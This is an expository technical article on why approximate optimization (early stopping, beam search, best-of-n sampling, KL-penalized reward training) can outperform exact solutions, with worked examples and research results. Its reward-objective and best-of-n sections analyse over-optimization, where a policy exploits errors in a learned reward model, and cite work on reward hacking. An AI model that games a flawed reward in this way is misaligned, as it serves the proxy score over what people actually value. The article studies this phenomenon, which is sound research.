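# When an approximate alignment objective beats the exact one it approximates

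## What exact and approximate mean, and what implicit regularization is

Machine learning systems learn by optimization: a developer chooses a number, such as the average error on a set of examples or a score from an automatic judge, and a program adjusts the system's parameters in small steps to lower or raise it. This number is the stated objective. It is rarely the same as the intended goal, which is what the developer wants and measures separately. For example, a team may train a translation system to give high probability to human translations, but its intended goal is text that readers find accurate and fluent.

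The optimization is almost always approximate. Training ends before the error stops falling, a small random batch of examples stands in for the whole data set, or an easy formula replaces one that nobody can compute. The exact solution is the true optimum of the stated objective, even if nobody can reach it. Surprisingly, in several well-measured cases the approximate answer serves the intended goal better than a more exact treatment of the same objective. Part of the explanation for that success must therefore lie in the procedure, not only in the stated objective.

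Regularization steers learning towards simpler or more cautious solutions, so that a system does not fit the noise in its data. It is explicit when a developer adds a term to the objective, such as a penalty on large parameters. In implicit regularization, the preference for such solutions comes from the training procedure and not from any term in the objective. The distinction matters for AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems behave as their designers and users intend, because alignment researchers commonly justify a training loss by deriving it from an objective and describing that objective's optimum. If the trained model is far from that optimum, the derivation may explain little of the model's behavior.

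### Three ways to be inexact

A solver can stop before it finds the optimum of its objective. Gradient descent, the standard training method, moves the parameters in small steps, each in the direction that lowers the loss fastest. Early stopping ends this process before the loss reaches its minimum, usually at the best score on held-out data. A program that searches for the most probable translation but examines only a few candidates also stops early. The result then depends on where the solver started and which path it took, as well as on the objective.

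A program can use an estimate in place of the exact objective or its gradient. An estimator's bias is its average error, and its variance is how much it fluctuates from sample to sample. Unbiased noise in the gradient changes the path optimization takes but not the objective, whereas bias means the program in effect optimizes something other than the objective its developers wrote down.

When a quantity is too hard to compute, training can maximize a lower bound on it instead. The bound equals the true quantity minus a shortfall, so training can raise the bound either by raising the quantity or by shrinking the shortfall. The shortfall therefore acts as an unintended penalty. A tighter bound weakens this penalty, which is an improvement only if the penalty wasn't helping.

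### When an exact solution can lose

The exact solution is the one that ranks highest on the stated objective. If the intended goal ranks all possible solutions in the same order, the exact solution is also the best for the goal, and no approximation can beat it. So when an approximation wins, either the objective and the goal rank some solutions differently, or neither method reached the optimum in the time it had.

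Differences commonly arise in several ways. The training data are finite, so the loss on them only estimates the loss on new cases. If the model has the wrong form, the parameters that fit best overall may do poorly in the situations that matter. An objective that is itself learned, such as a model of human judgement, has its own errors.

An approximate method can also win because training time is limited. If one method takes exact but slow steps and another takes noisy but fast ones, the noisy method may reach a better value of the stated objective in the same hours of computation because it takes more steps. Regularization isn't needed to explain this result, and comparing the two final objective values will usually reveal it.

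An approximation can beat the exact objective on a full budget only if that objective differs from the goal. The procedure must also tend to avoid solutions that the objective overrates, but it can just as easily tend to avoid good ones.

### The reward objective in alignment

The objective behind much of alignment training has an exact solution that fits on one line, which makes it a useful first case. A language model assigns a probability to every possible response y to a prompt x. Seen as such a distribution, the model is a policy, written π(y|x). Training starts from a reference model π₀, the model to which the policy is meant to stay close. People compare pairs of responses, and a reward model learns from their comparisons to give each response a score r(x,y). Training then raises

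expected reward − β · KL(π ‖ π₀),

where the expectation runs over responses drawn from the policy. KL(π ‖ π₀), the KL divergence, is the average of log(π/π₀) over those same responses. It is zero when the two distributions agree and positive otherwise, and KL(π₀ ‖ π) is in general a different number. The coefficient β sets how much reward must be gained to justify a given departure from the reference.

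*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) first considers training without the KL penalty, where the exact solution puts all its probability on the single highest-scoring text. This collapse is a property of the optimum, so it would occur even with a perfect reward model. Any model trained on expected reward alone that still writes varied text is therefore an inexact solution, unless many texts tie for the top score. The paper cites reports of lost fluency and diversity under such training in summarization, dialogue, story generation and other tasks.

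With the penalty, the optimum is

q(y|x) = π₀(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. *Direct Preference Optimization*, whose preference loss builds on this formula, derives it in an appendix (*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023)). A shorter proof appears in *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026). Write both terms of the objective as one average over the policy's responses, and substitute the definition of q. The objective becomes

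β · log Z(x) − β · KL(π ‖ q).

The first term does not depend on the policy. The second is largest, at zero, only when π equals q, so q is the unique optimum. *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (2026), a paper on reward hacking, describes the two extremes of β. In the notation used here, a very large β gives back the reference model, and as β approaches zero the optimum simply maximizes reward over the responses the reference model can produce.

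For example, a prompt might have three possible responses. The reference model gives them probabilities 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, and the reward model scores them 0, 1 and 2. At β = 1, the optimal policy gives them probabilities 0.21, 0.47 and 0.32. Expected reward rises from 0.60 to 1.10, and the policy's KL divergence from the reference model is 0.26.

Suppose the reward model is wrong about the third response, and people in fact value it at 0. The average value to people is then 0.40 under the reference model, 0.47 under the optimal policy for β = 1, and 0.33 under the optimal policy for β = 0.5. It falls towards 0 as β does. This is over-optimization, in which further gains on the stated objective reduce performance on the intended goal. The optimal policy for β = 1 is only an approximate solution of the β = 0.5 objective, but it is better for people than the exact solution.

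*Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) uses separate symbols for the true reward and the proxy that developers have, and defines an optimal policy for each. Korbak and colleagues similarly distinguish two ways to fail. The target distribution may not capture what people want, or training may not get close to the target. They present this separation as an advantage because developers can choose a target without deciding how to approximate it. But errors in training can offset errors in the target, and better optimization removes that offset.

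Korbak and colleagues attribute the method's success to divergence minimization, because reward maximization degenerates without it and divergence minimization gives comparable results without reinforcement learning. This is fair evidence that the penalty matters, but it does not establish that trained models resemble the target q. Korbak and colleagues also note that the network may be unable to represent q.

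### Early stopping in least squares

In most of machine learning, nobody can compute the exact solution and compare it with the approximation, but in least squares regression we can. Least squares fits a linear rule to n noisy examples by minimizing the average squared error. There are formulas for the exact fit, for every point that training passes through on the way to it, and for the expected error of each. The version below is from *A Continuous-Time View of Early Stopping for Least Squares* (Ali, Kolter and Tibshirani, 2018).

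In coordinates aligned with the eigenvectors of the inputs' second-moment matrix, each coefficient belongs to one eigenvector, whose eigenvalue s measures how much the inputs vary in that direction. If the coefficient is b in the exact fit and currently z, the mismatch adds ½s(b − z)² to the training loss. When s is small, even a large mismatch adds little to the loss. The data also determine the true coefficient least precisely in these directions, because the standard error of b is σ/√(ns) for n training examples and noise of standard deviation σ.

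Gradient flow is gradient descent with infinitely small steps. In each direction it obeys

dz/dt = s(b − z), with z = 0 at the start,

and the solution is z(t) = (1 − exp(−st)) · b. At time t, then, training has recovered a fraction 1 − exp(−st) of the exact coefficient. Strong directions fill in quickly and weak ones slowly.

Ridge regression gets a similar effect by adding a penalty to the objective, equal to λ times the sum of squared coefficients. Its solution keeps a fraction s/(s + λ). When λ = 1/t, the two fractions are both close to st for small st and both approach one for large st, but no choice of λ makes them equal for every s.

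For example, a problem might have two directions with eigenvalues 10 and 0.1, true coefficients 1 and 0.2, and exact-fit standard errors 0.1 and 1. The exact fit is unbiased, but in the weak direction its standard error is five times the true coefficient. The expected errors below are squared bias plus variance. The last column weights each direction's error by its eigenvalue, which turns coefficient error into prediction error on the training inputs.

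| Solution | Strong direction | Weak direction | Total coefficient error | Prediction error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start, both coefficients zero | 1.000 | 0.040 | 1.040 | 10.004 |
| Stopped at t = 1 | 0.010 | 0.042 | 0.052 | 0.104 |
| Ridge, λ = 1 | 0.017 | 0.041 | 0.058 | 0.169 |
| Stopped at t = 10 | 0.010 | 0.405 | 0.415 | 0.140 |
| Exact fit | 0.010 | 1.000 | 1.010 | 0.200 |

At t = 1, training has kept 99.995% of the strong coefficient and 9.5% of the weak one. Stopping there adds a small bias in the weak direction and removes nearly all of the variance. How much this helps depends on the intended goal. Early stopping cuts the coefficient error about twentyfold but the prediction error only about in half, because the weak direction matters little for prediction on these inputs.

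The exact fit does worse here because of the particular coefficient and amount of data. If the true weak coefficient were 2 instead of 0.2, the exact fit would still have an error of 1.01, while the solution stopped at t = 1 would have an error of 3.29. With the coefficient at 0.2 but a hundred times as much data, the exact fit's error falls to 0.010 and the stopped solution's falls only to 0.033. Early stopping relies on weak directions carrying little signal, and with enough data it is no longer worth using, at least at a fixed stopping time.

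Ali and colleagues prove that the point that gradient flow reaches at time t is the exact solution to least squares with a penalty of s/(exp(ts) − 1) on the squared coefficient in each direction. At t = 1 in the example, the penalty is 0.00045 for the strong direction and 0.95 for the weak one, while ridge uses 1 for both. The stopped solution is also the best possible estimate under a certain prior belief about the coefficients, which makes the bet explicit. In the example, the belief is that the strong coefficient is typically around 15 in size and the weak one around 0.3, so a true weak coefficient of 0.2 fits the belief but 2 does not. Whether a solution is approximate therefore depends on the objective, since the stopped solution only approximately solves the problem the developer wrote down but exactly solves the penalized problem, which nobody wrote down.

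### How good early stopping can be

Practitioners used early stopping long before they had such results. Ali and colleagues trace it to work on ill-posed inverse problems in 1974 and on neural networks in 1989. Their main theorem limits how much worse early stopping can do than a ridge penalty. With λ = 1/t, the expected squared coefficient error of gradient flow is at most 1.6862 times that of ridge, for any true coefficients, inputs and stopping time t. The proof uses two elementary inequalities. The bias bound follows from exp(−x) ≤ 1/(1 + x), and the variance bound follows from squaring 1 − exp(−x) ≤ 1.2985 · x/(1 + x).

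The theorem extends to prediction error on the training inputs. For new inputs, the proof covers only the average over true coefficients that are equally likely to point in any direction, and the general case remained open in the paper. Under the same assumption, with both methods tuned as well as possible, early stopping's error is between 1 and 1.2147 times ridge's. It can't be lower than ridge's because ridge is optimal when the signal is spread evenly over all directions. In simulations with 500 examples and 1,000 features, the two tuned errors differed by less than half a percent.

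Wu, Bartlett and colleagues (2025) settled most of the open question in *Risk Comparisons in Linear Regression*. They assume that the true relationship is linear, that the signal is not too large relative to the noise, and that the inputs meet some regularity conditions. On every such problem, well-stopped gradient descent has a prediction error on new inputs at most a constant factor times ridge's. On some problems, ridge is worse by a factor that grows as a power of the sample size, even at its best λ. The example suggests why. Ridge cannot suppress the weak direction without also shrinking the strong one, and at λ = 1 it loses 9% of the strong coefficient, while early stopping loses almost none. The total coefficient error is about 0.048 for early stopping at the best t and 0.058 for ridge at the best λ.

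Noisy steps regularize in another way. Wu and colleagues compared gradient descent on the full data with stochastic gradient descent that takes one step per example and sees each example once. They found that neither is always better. In a family of problems they constructed, with at least n² dimensions for n examples, the error of full gradient descent falls no faster than n^(−0.2), no matter when it stops. A single stochastic pass gets an error of order (log n)/n. This holds even when the labels have no noise and the exact fit reproduces every training example. In that case, the objective differs from the goal only because there are too few examples to determine the coefficients. For problems whose eigenvalues fall off fast and smoothly, full gradient descent is again never worse by more than a constant factor.

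### The general idea

Least squares is a convenient special case. Mahoney and Orecchia (2010), in *Implementing regularization implicitly via approximate eigenvector computation*, asked more generally which regularized objective an approximation algorithm solves exactly. Their example came from network analysis, where analysts split a network into two communities by computing a particular eigenvector of the graph Laplacian matrix. This eigenvector gives each node a number that changes as little as possible across links. On very large networks, analysts often run a random walk for a limited number of steps and use the result instead of the eigenvector.

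Mahoney and Orecchia restate the problem so that its solution is a probability distribution over vectors. Without a penalty, the optimum puts all the probability on a single eigenvector. They prove that three common shortcuts each give the exact optimum when a different penalty is added. Heat diffusion over the network for a set time corresponds to an entropy penalty. PageRank, known for ranking web pages, corresponds to a penalty built from a determinant. A truncated lazy random walk, in which the walker sometimes stays put, corresponds to a matrix-norm penalty whose exponent p depends on the number of steps. The exponent is 1.1 for ten steps and approaches 1 as the walk gets longer. At p = 1, the penalty is the same for every permitted solution, so it has no effect.

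These equivalence theorems identify the penalty but don't show that it suits any particular network, and they hold for the restated problem, not the original one over single vectors. The paper offers an intuition for the benefit itself, based on power iteration, which finds the leading eigenvector by repeatedly multiplying a vector by the matrix. After three multiplications, the result still contains some of the other eigenvectors. This makes it a worse answer for the given matrix but perhaps a better one for the process that generated the matrix, since the data are one noisy draw from that process.

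Mahoney (2012), in *Approximate Computation and Implicit Regularization for Very Large-scale Data Analysis*, generalized this, arguing that approximate computation can by itself regularize, and so can be both faster and better than solving the same problem exactly. One of his examples is the search for clusters with few links to the outside, relative to their size. Finding the best such cluster is intractable, so algorithms approximate it. On a network of authors and papers, flow-based algorithms generally found clusters with better objective scores, while spectral algorithms, which use eigenvectors, generally found "nicer" ones, with shorter paths between members and better internal connections.

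Mahoney wrote that he knew of no precise theorem for this case comparable to the one for eigenvectors. The analysts also chose the niceness measures themselves, rather than using a score on some later task. Mahoney considered the objection that the objective was wrong and needed replacing with a better one. He replied that the better objective would probably be intractable too, so analysts would have to approximate it and would face the same issue.

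Much of the deep learning literature also uses "implicit regularization" to mean an optimizer's tendency to find solutions that generalize well among the many that fit the training data equally well. In *Geometry of Optimization and Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning*, Neyshabur, Tomioka and colleagues (2017) trained networks with one hidden layer to convergence on small image data sets, with no explicit penalty. On the MNIST digit images, 32 hidden units were enough to fit every training example, but test error kept falling as the networks grew larger. The larger networks had many exact solutions, most of which would do badly on new images, and the optimizer found good ones. Because these solutions were all exact, this is not a case of an approximation beating the exact objective. A claim that implicit regularization explains a result can therefore mean either that training stopped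 early at a good solution or that it converged to one, and a longer training run would distinguish the two.

The most general current account of the stopping kind comes from Paik, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Basic Inequalities for First-Order Optimization Algorithms with Applications to Statistical Risk Analysis*. It covers any smooth convex loss f, which takes in logistic and Poisson regression. For gradient descent from θ₀ with a small enough step size η, and for any comparison point z whatever, the loss after T steps satisfies

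f(θ_T) − f(z) ≤ (‖θ₀ − z‖² − ‖θ_T − z‖²) / (2ηT).

Training for T steps thus does nearly as well as any point close to the start, and the distance that counts as close grows with ηT. It follows that the stopped solution behaves like a ridge solution with λ = 1/(ηT), up to a factor of four in the penalty. This result is much less precise than the least-squares results, and it does not apply to neural networks, because their losses are not convex.

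In the same paper, Paik and colleagues also give an exact result for exponentiated gradient descent, which updates a probability distribution by multiplying each probability by a factor and rescaling. When the loss is an average over the distribution, stopping after T steps gives the optimum of the same loss plus a KL penalty with coefficient 1/(ηT). For the reward objective, the loss is minus the reward and the descent starts from the reference model. Each step then multiplies a response's probability by exp(η · r) and rescales, and after T steps the policy is q with β = 1/(ηT).

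In the three-response example, a step size of 0.1 reaches the β = 1 policy after ten steps and the β = 0.5 policy after twenty. Ten steps of reward maximization with no penalty are better for people than twenty, and far better than training to convergence. This exact match between step counts and β values requires an algorithm that adjusts the probability of each response separately. A language model has far too many possible responses for that, and because they all share one set of parameters, a step that raises the probability of one response also changes the probabilities of others. How closely a real training run follows the same path has to be measured.

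## Searching for the most probable translation

Machine translation is one of the few areas where researchers have computed the exact solution for a large neural network and compared it with the usual approximation. The stated objective is the probability that the model assigns to a translation. The trained model stays fixed, and only the thoroughness of the search for the most probable translation varies. The most thorough search produces by far the worst translations.

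### How a model scores a translation

A neural machine translation (NMT) model writes from left to right in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it gives a probability to every token in its vocabulary, based on the source sentence x and the tokens written so far. One special token marks the end of the sentence. The score of a complete translation y is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens:

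log P(y|x) = Σ log P(yⱼ | x, y₁, …, yⱼ₋₁).

Training raises this score for human translations, so an obvious way to translate a new sentence is to look for the y with the highest score. This y is the mode of the model's distribution, and searching for it is called maximum a posteriori (MAP) decoding.

Every term in the sum is negative, so each extra token lowers the score. The shortest possible output is an empty translation, which consists of only the end marker, so its score has one term. Suppose a model gives the end marker a probability of 0.001 at the first step, and gives 0.7 to each of the 21 tokens in a good translation, counting its end marker. The good translation then has a probability of 0.7²¹, or about 0.00056, so the empty one is more probable. If the good translation had only 11 tokens, its probability would be about 0.02, making it about 20 times as probable as the empty one.

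With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are more possible translations of up to 20 tokens than atoms in the observable universe, so translation systems search only a few of them. Greedy search takes the most probable token at each step. Beam search keeps the n best partial translations, extends each with every token in the vocabulary, and keeps the n best results. Finished translations stay in the beam with their scores unchanged while the others get longer. The search can end when the best translation in the beam is finished. *A Call for Clarity in Beam Search* (2022) points out that common software libraries instead stop once n translations have finished.

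In the example, greedy search rejects the empty translation at the first step because the end marker has probability 0.001 and another token has probability 0.7. A narrow beam of width n also drops it if at least n other first tokens have probabilities above 0.001. A wide enough beam keeps it. Its score then stays fixed while the good translation's score keeps falling, so the search ends up returning the empty translation.

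### Exact search

Stahlberg and Byrne (2019), in *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, made the search exact. Their program first runs beam search to get a score to beat. It then searches depth-first, following one partial translation to its end before trying alternatives. Extra tokens can only lower a score, so the program abandons any partial translation that already scores below the best complete one. It tries the end marker first at every step, which often raises the score to beat early on. This pruning removes only translations that would score below one already found, so the program returns the highest-scoring translation.

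They translated 2,169 English news sentences into German with the smaller "base" version of the Transformer, the network design behind most current language models. They measured quality with BLEU, which scores output from 0 to 100 by how well its short word sequences match a human reference translation, and penalizes output that is too short.

| Search | BLEU | Output length ÷ reference length | Sentences where search missed the optimum | Empty translations |
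|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 29.3 | 1.02 | 73.6% | 0% |
| Beam search, n = 10 | 30.3 | 1.00 | 57.7% | 0% |
| Exact | 2.1 | 0.06 | 0% | 51.8% |

For more than half of the sentences, the most probable translation was the empty one. Beam search did well only because it usually failed to find the most probable translation. Even a beam of 100, which took ten times as long as a beam of 10, missed it for 53.6% of sentences. The problem was worst for long sentences, and above 40 tokens the most probable translation was almost always empty. A better model reduced the problem but did not remove it. For a larger Transformer with a beam-search BLEU of 31.7, the most probable translation was empty for 25.8% of sentences.

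### Holding the length fixed

Stahlberg and Byrne then tested how much of the damage came from length by requiring every output to be at least a quarter as long as its source. Many outputs were still only 0.3 to 0.5 times the source length, so the bias towards short output extends beyond the empty translation.

Next they restricted exact search to translations of the same length as the beam-search output. Pruning is less effective with a length limit, and they gave up on any sentence that took more than a day. The results below therefore cover only 48.3% of the test set. These sentences were easier, with beam search scoring 37.0 on them compared with 30.3 on the full test set.

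| Search on the smaller set | BLEU |
|---|---|
| Beam search, n = 10 | 37.0 |
| Exact, any length | 27.2 |
| Exact, same length as the beam-search output | 37.0 |
| Exact, same length as the human reference | 37.9 |

Unrestricted exact search scores 9.8 points lower than beam search, but fixing the output length closes the gap. On these sentences, beam search therefore does better because its output has the right length. Among translations of that length, finding the most probable one doesn't change the score.

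Length normalization, a common remedy, divides the log-probability by the length of the translation. With it, exact search produced output of about the right length and scored 36.4, still below the 37.0 for ordinary beam search. Stahlberg and Byrne concluded that normalization does not fix the underlying fault in the model. However, beam search on the normalized score reached only 36.3, about the same as exact search, so the remaining gap comes from changing the objective and not from searching it exactly.

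### Early improbable tokens

The problem shows up in the length of the output, but length does not explain why beam search avoids it. In *Empirical Analysis of Beam Search Performance Degradation in Neural Sequence Models*, Cohen and Beck (2019) found that, across three text-generation tasks, wider beams favor outputs that begin with very improbable tokens and continue with highly probable ones. These outputs tended to score worse on quality than less probable outputs without the pattern. The empty translation is an extreme case because it is a single very improbable token, with no later tokens to lower its score.

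If this account is right, banning such tokens should stop wide beams from reducing translation quality. Cohen and Beck banned any token whose probability was too far below that of the best available token, and the loss of quality at large widths disappeared.

### Beam search as the exact solution of another objective

Meister, Vieira and Cotterell (2020), in *If Beam Search is the Answer, What was the Question?*, asked which objective beam search solves exactly, much as Mahoney and Orecchia did for approximate eigenvectors. Their answer uses surprisal, the negative log-probability of a token. Let uₜ be the surprisal of the token chosen at step t, and mₜ the lowest surprisal available at that step. The new objective is to maximize

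log P(y|x) − λ · Σ (uₜ − mₜ)².

The penalty is zero when every token is the most probable one available. Meister and colleagues prove that greedy search gives the exact optimum as λ goes to infinity, and that a similar penalty on sets of n translations gives beam search.

In the example, the end marker has a surprisal of 6.91 at the first step, and the lowest surprisal available there is 0.36, so the empty translation has a penalty of 42.9λ. If the good translation takes the most probable token at every step, its penalty is zero. The empty translation's log-probability is only 0.58 higher, so any λ above about 0.014 makes the good translation the optimum.

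The theorem by itself doesn't explain why beam search works, because the penalty only measures departures from greedy choices, and a researcher could write a similar penalty for a bad algorithm. Meister and colleagues therefore also claim that the penalty favors a property people like in text. According to the uniform information density hypothesis in cognitive science, speakers prefer to spread information evenly over a sentence. In "the family that you cook for", for instance, the optional "that" marks the start of the clause before its content arrives, so no single word conveys both.

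If this account is right, exact search should work well with any penalty that favors evenly spread surprisal. In translation experiments, exact search with the greedy penalty approached the BLEU score of the best beam search as λ increased, and translations with more even surprisal scored higher. In a test of wide beams on 1,000 English-French sentences, ordinary beam search fell from 36.4 BLEU at a width of 5 to 14.7 at a width of 500, while the versions with penalties still scored about 36.

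Two details weaken the case for evenness. Length normalization alone scored 35.1 at a width of 500, recovering most of the loss without reference to surprisal. The two penalties that measure evenness most directly, the variance of surprisal and the difference between neighboring tokens, did worse than the others. Meister and colleagues suggest that this is because these two do not also penalize high surprisal. If so, the penalties may help mainly by avoiding very improbable tokens, which is close to what Cohen and Beck proposed.

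On either account, beam search is a clear case of implicit regularization. Pruning biases the search against improbable early tokens, and the beam width controls the strength of that bias, much as the stopping time controls the strength of regularization in least squares.

### Is the mode the wrong target?

In *Is MAP Decoding All You Need?*, Eikema and Aziz (2020) blame the decision to search for the mode at all. A distribution can be accurate overall and still have an unrepresentative mode. If a coin lands heads 60% of the time, the most probable sequence of 100 tosses is 100 heads, but that sequence almost never occurs. *From Decoding to Meta-Generation* (2024), a survey of text-generation methods, describes related work showing that MAP outputs from language models also often fall outside the set of typical texts.

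To study the whole distribution, Eikema and Aziz drew 1,000 random translations per sentence from models translating between English and German, Sinhala or Nepali, in both directions. On sentences like those in training, the samples matched human translations fairly well in length, word choice and word order, whereas beam-search output was usually too short. The empty translation appeared at least once for 2.8% to 33.3% of test sentences, depending on the language pair. For those sentences, it made up only about 1.2 of the 1,000 samples on average. The empty translation can therefore be a model's most probable output even though sampling almost never produces it.

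If the mode is the problem, a rule that uses the whole distribution should do better. Eikema and Aziz tried minimum Bayes risk decoding, which draws a set of translations and picks the one most similar to the rest on average. With 30 samples, it beat beam search on the Sinhala and Nepali test sets by 26.0 to 24.3 on METEOR, another measure of similarity to a reference. On German it lost by 34.4 to 37.1. The account explains the failure of exact search better than the success of beam search, since beam-search outputs are often rare under the model too.

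It also predicts that exact search does less harm when there are few acceptable answers, because the mode then holds more of the probability. Stahlberg, Kulikov and Kumar (2022), in *Uncertainty Determines the Adequacy of the Mode and the Tractability of Decoding*, confirmed this by comparing translation and grammar correction with the same network design. Translation quality peaked at a beam width of 4 and then fell sharply. Grammar correction quality leveled off at a width of about 10. At larger widths, beam search found the true optimum for every sentence. The grammar model assigned its best correction 40% of the probability on average.

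Yoshida, Goyal and Gimpel (2023), in *MAP's not dead yet*, showed that even a perfectly trained model's most probable output can be bad if its training data contain a little noise. Suppose a sentence has 20 equally likely good translations, and a fraction ε of the training examples contain one of 10 equally likely bad outputs instead. Each good translation has probability (1 − ε)/20 and each bad output has probability ε/10, so a good translation remains the most probable output as long as ε is below one third. A scientific paper, however, might have 2¹⁰⁰ equally good abstracts. With the same 10 bad outputs, a bad one becomes the most probable once ε exceeds about 8 × 10⁻³⁰, and any real data set would have more noise than that.

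Yoshida and colleagues searched for the most probable output of a given length, up to 12 tokens, in a Chinese-English translation model and a story-writing model. The results were almost always fluent once the length allowed a full sentence. This agrees with Stahlberg and Byrne's result and suggests that a narrower objective can make the most probable output a good target again.

### A model with very little error

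If exact search fails because the model fits the data badly, it should not fail for a model that fits very well. He, Sun and colleagues (2023) tested this with English and German in *Empirical Analysis of Beam Search Curse and Search Errors with Model Errors*. They trained Transformers without the usual regularization until the models predicted about 95% of tokens correctly on the training data, then had them translate 2,000 of the training sentences. They limited exact search to outputs at least a quarter as long as the source, so empty translations do not affect the comparison.

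| Test | Direction | Exact search BLEU | Beam search BLEU, n = 5 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New sentences, ordinary model | English to German | 27.33 | 30.49 | −3.16 |
| New sentences, ordinary model | German to English | 32.80 | 35.70 | −2.90 |
| Training sentences, low-error model | English to German | 52.47 | 53.80 | −1.33 |
| Training sentences, low-error model | German to English | 58.51 | 60.23 | −1.72 |

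The gap shrank but did not close, so poor fit explains only part of it. But the low-error models were still far from perfect. At 95% accuracy per token, a model with independent errors would get every token of a 30-token sentence right only about a fifth of the time. The experiment also changed the sentences and the regularization together, so it cannot separate their effects.

In the low-error English-German test, exact and beam search had equal BLEU scores on 1,606 of the 2,000 sentences, while exact search was worse on 259 and better on 135. Exact search tended to do worse where it had found a much more probable output than beam search.

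He and colleagues attribute this to the training loss, which teaches a model to rank the correct next token above other tokens after a correct beginning, but not to lower that token's probability after a wrong beginning. A translation can therefore start with a mistake, continue with very high probabilities and score higher overall than the human reference. This could produce the pattern that Cohen and Beck observed, even in a model that fits its data well.

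### Large language models

The most probable output can also be empty in larger, general-purpose models. Yoshida and colleagues ran exact search on LLaMA-7B, a language model with 7 billion parameters, and found that the most probable response was empty for 70.7% of 1,000 instructions. For Alpaca and Guanaco, two versions trained further to follow instructions, the figures were 16% and 7.7%. The search also found faults that fixing the length alone would not remove. LLaMA's most probable response often repeated the prompt, and for 46 prompts Alpaca's was a placeholder meaning "no output".

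More recent studies of larger models have tested wider beams instead of exact search. *The Art of Scaling Test-Time Compute for Large Language Models* (Agarwal, Sengupta and Chakraborty, 2025) tested eight models with 7 to 235 billion parameters on competition mathematics and graduate-level science questions. Wider beams either lowered accuracy or left it about the same. For the reasoning models DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, accuracy dropped sharply above a beam width of 2. In *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt* (2026), using a beam of 4 scored by the model's own probabilities lowered a Llama model's results by 5.4 points and a Mistral model's by 3.9, and made almost no difference for a Qwen model. All three models improved when a separately trained verifier scored the candidates instead.

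A moderately wide beam can still help with translation. In *Assessing the Impact of Typological Features on Multilingual Machine Translation*, Hirak, Jumelet and Bisazza (2026) translated English into 124 languages with the specialized model NLLB-200 and found that roughly half of the languages benefited from a beam of 7, the widest they tried. According to *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026), developers had largely abandoned beam search for conversation and creative writing by 2026.

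Zenn and Geiping (2026), in *When are likely answers right?*, give a general condition for when a search for more probable text helps. They consider a distribution proportional to P(y|x)^α. At α = 1 this is the original model, and as α grows it concentrates on the mode. If f(y) is any measure of quality, then

d/dα E[f(y)] = Cov(f(y), log P(y|x)),

where the mean and the covariance are both taken over the distribution at the current α. Pushing towards more probable responses therefore improves average quality only while quality and log-probability are positively correlated among responses to the same prompt.

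Zenn and Geiping measured the correlation between an answer's probability and its correctness in Qwen and Olmo models on six benchmarks. Across different questions, more probable answers were usually more likely to be correct, especially in mathematics. Among several responses to the same question, the correlation was often weak and had no consistent sign, although it was stronger where the model was more accurate. Probability was therefore less useful for choosing the best answer to a question, as a search must do, than for predicting which questions a model could answer. Accordingly, changing the decoding settings almost always produced more probable text but did not reliably make it more accurate. Their beam search used length normalization and a width of at most 3, so bias towards short output is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

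## Searching for the answer a learned scorer likes best

In the translation experiments, search looked for the translation with the highest probability under the model. Developers can instead train a separate model to score responses, then search for the response with the highest score. A more thorough search can again give worse answers, this time because of errors in the learned scorer.

### Best-of-n sampling

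Best-of-n sampling draws n responses from a language model, scores each with a reward model and returns the highest-scoring one. The stated objective is the learned score, and the intended goal is the quality the score estimates. As n grows, the result approaches the exact solution, which is the highest-scoring response the language model can produce.

In the earlier three-response example, the reference model gives the responses probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, the reward model scores them 0, 1 and 2, and people value the third at 0 instead of 2. Best-of-n returns the third response whenever it appears among the n samples, which happens with probability 1 − 0.9ⁿ. It returns the second with probability 0.9ⁿ − 0.5ⁿ.

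| n | Chance of second response | Chance of third response | Average score | Average value to people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| 3 | 0.60 | 0.27 | 1.15 | 0.60 |
| 10 | 0.35 | 0.65 | 1.65 | 0.35 |
| 30 | 0.04 | 0.96 | 1.96 | 0.04 |

Best-of-n is best for people at n = 3. At first, extra samples mostly replace the worthless first response with the second, but later ones mostly add chances to draw the overrated third. The optimal policy under a KL penalty never gets above 0.47 in this example, for any β. That policy depends on how high the third response's score is, whereas best-of-n uses only the ranking.

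A small number of samples, n, acts as implicit regularization because it keeps the output close to what the reference model would have written. If the model rarely produces the same response twice, the KL divergence from the reference is very nearly log n − (n − 1)/n, which is 1.8 for 16 samples and 5.9 for 1,000.

### How selection inflates a score

The reward model in the example always makes the same mistake about the same response, but random errors cause a different problem. Suppose each score is the true quality plus independent Gaussian noise with mean zero and standard deviation σ. A single score is then correct on average, but the highest of n scores is too high on average, because choosing the highest score favors responses with positive noise.

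To find the size of this selection effect, let m be the expected value of the largest of the n noise terms. For any positive t, exp(t·m) is at most the average of exp(t × largest noise), because the exponential function is convex. That is in turn at most the sum of the averages for all n terms, each of which equals exp(t²σ²/2). Therefore

exp(t·m) ≤ n · exp(t²σ²/2), which gives m ≤ (log n)/t + tσ²/2.

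The right-hand side is smallest at t = √(2 log n)/σ, where it equals σ√(2 log n). For 16 candidates, this bound is 2.35σ and the true value is 1.77σ. For 1,000 candidates, they are 3.72σ and 3.24σ. The inflation grows without limit, but very slowly.

Inflated scores alone do no harm. If all the candidates are equally good, for example, any choice is fine. Selection lowers quality only if it favors bad candidates over good ones.

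### A limit on the number of candidates

*More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt* uses the selection effect to derive a limit on useful search. It assumes that exactly one of the n candidates is correct and that its true quality is higher than that of the others by Δ. The correct candidate gets only one draw of noise, so its score has no inflation. The best of the n − 1 wrong candidates gets a bonus of about σ√(2 log(n − 1)). This bonus exceeds Δ once there are more than

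1 + exp(Δ²/(2σ²))

candidates. The limit is about 2.6 candidates when Δ/σ is 1 and about 16 when it is 2.33, so a moderately better scorer allows a much wider search.

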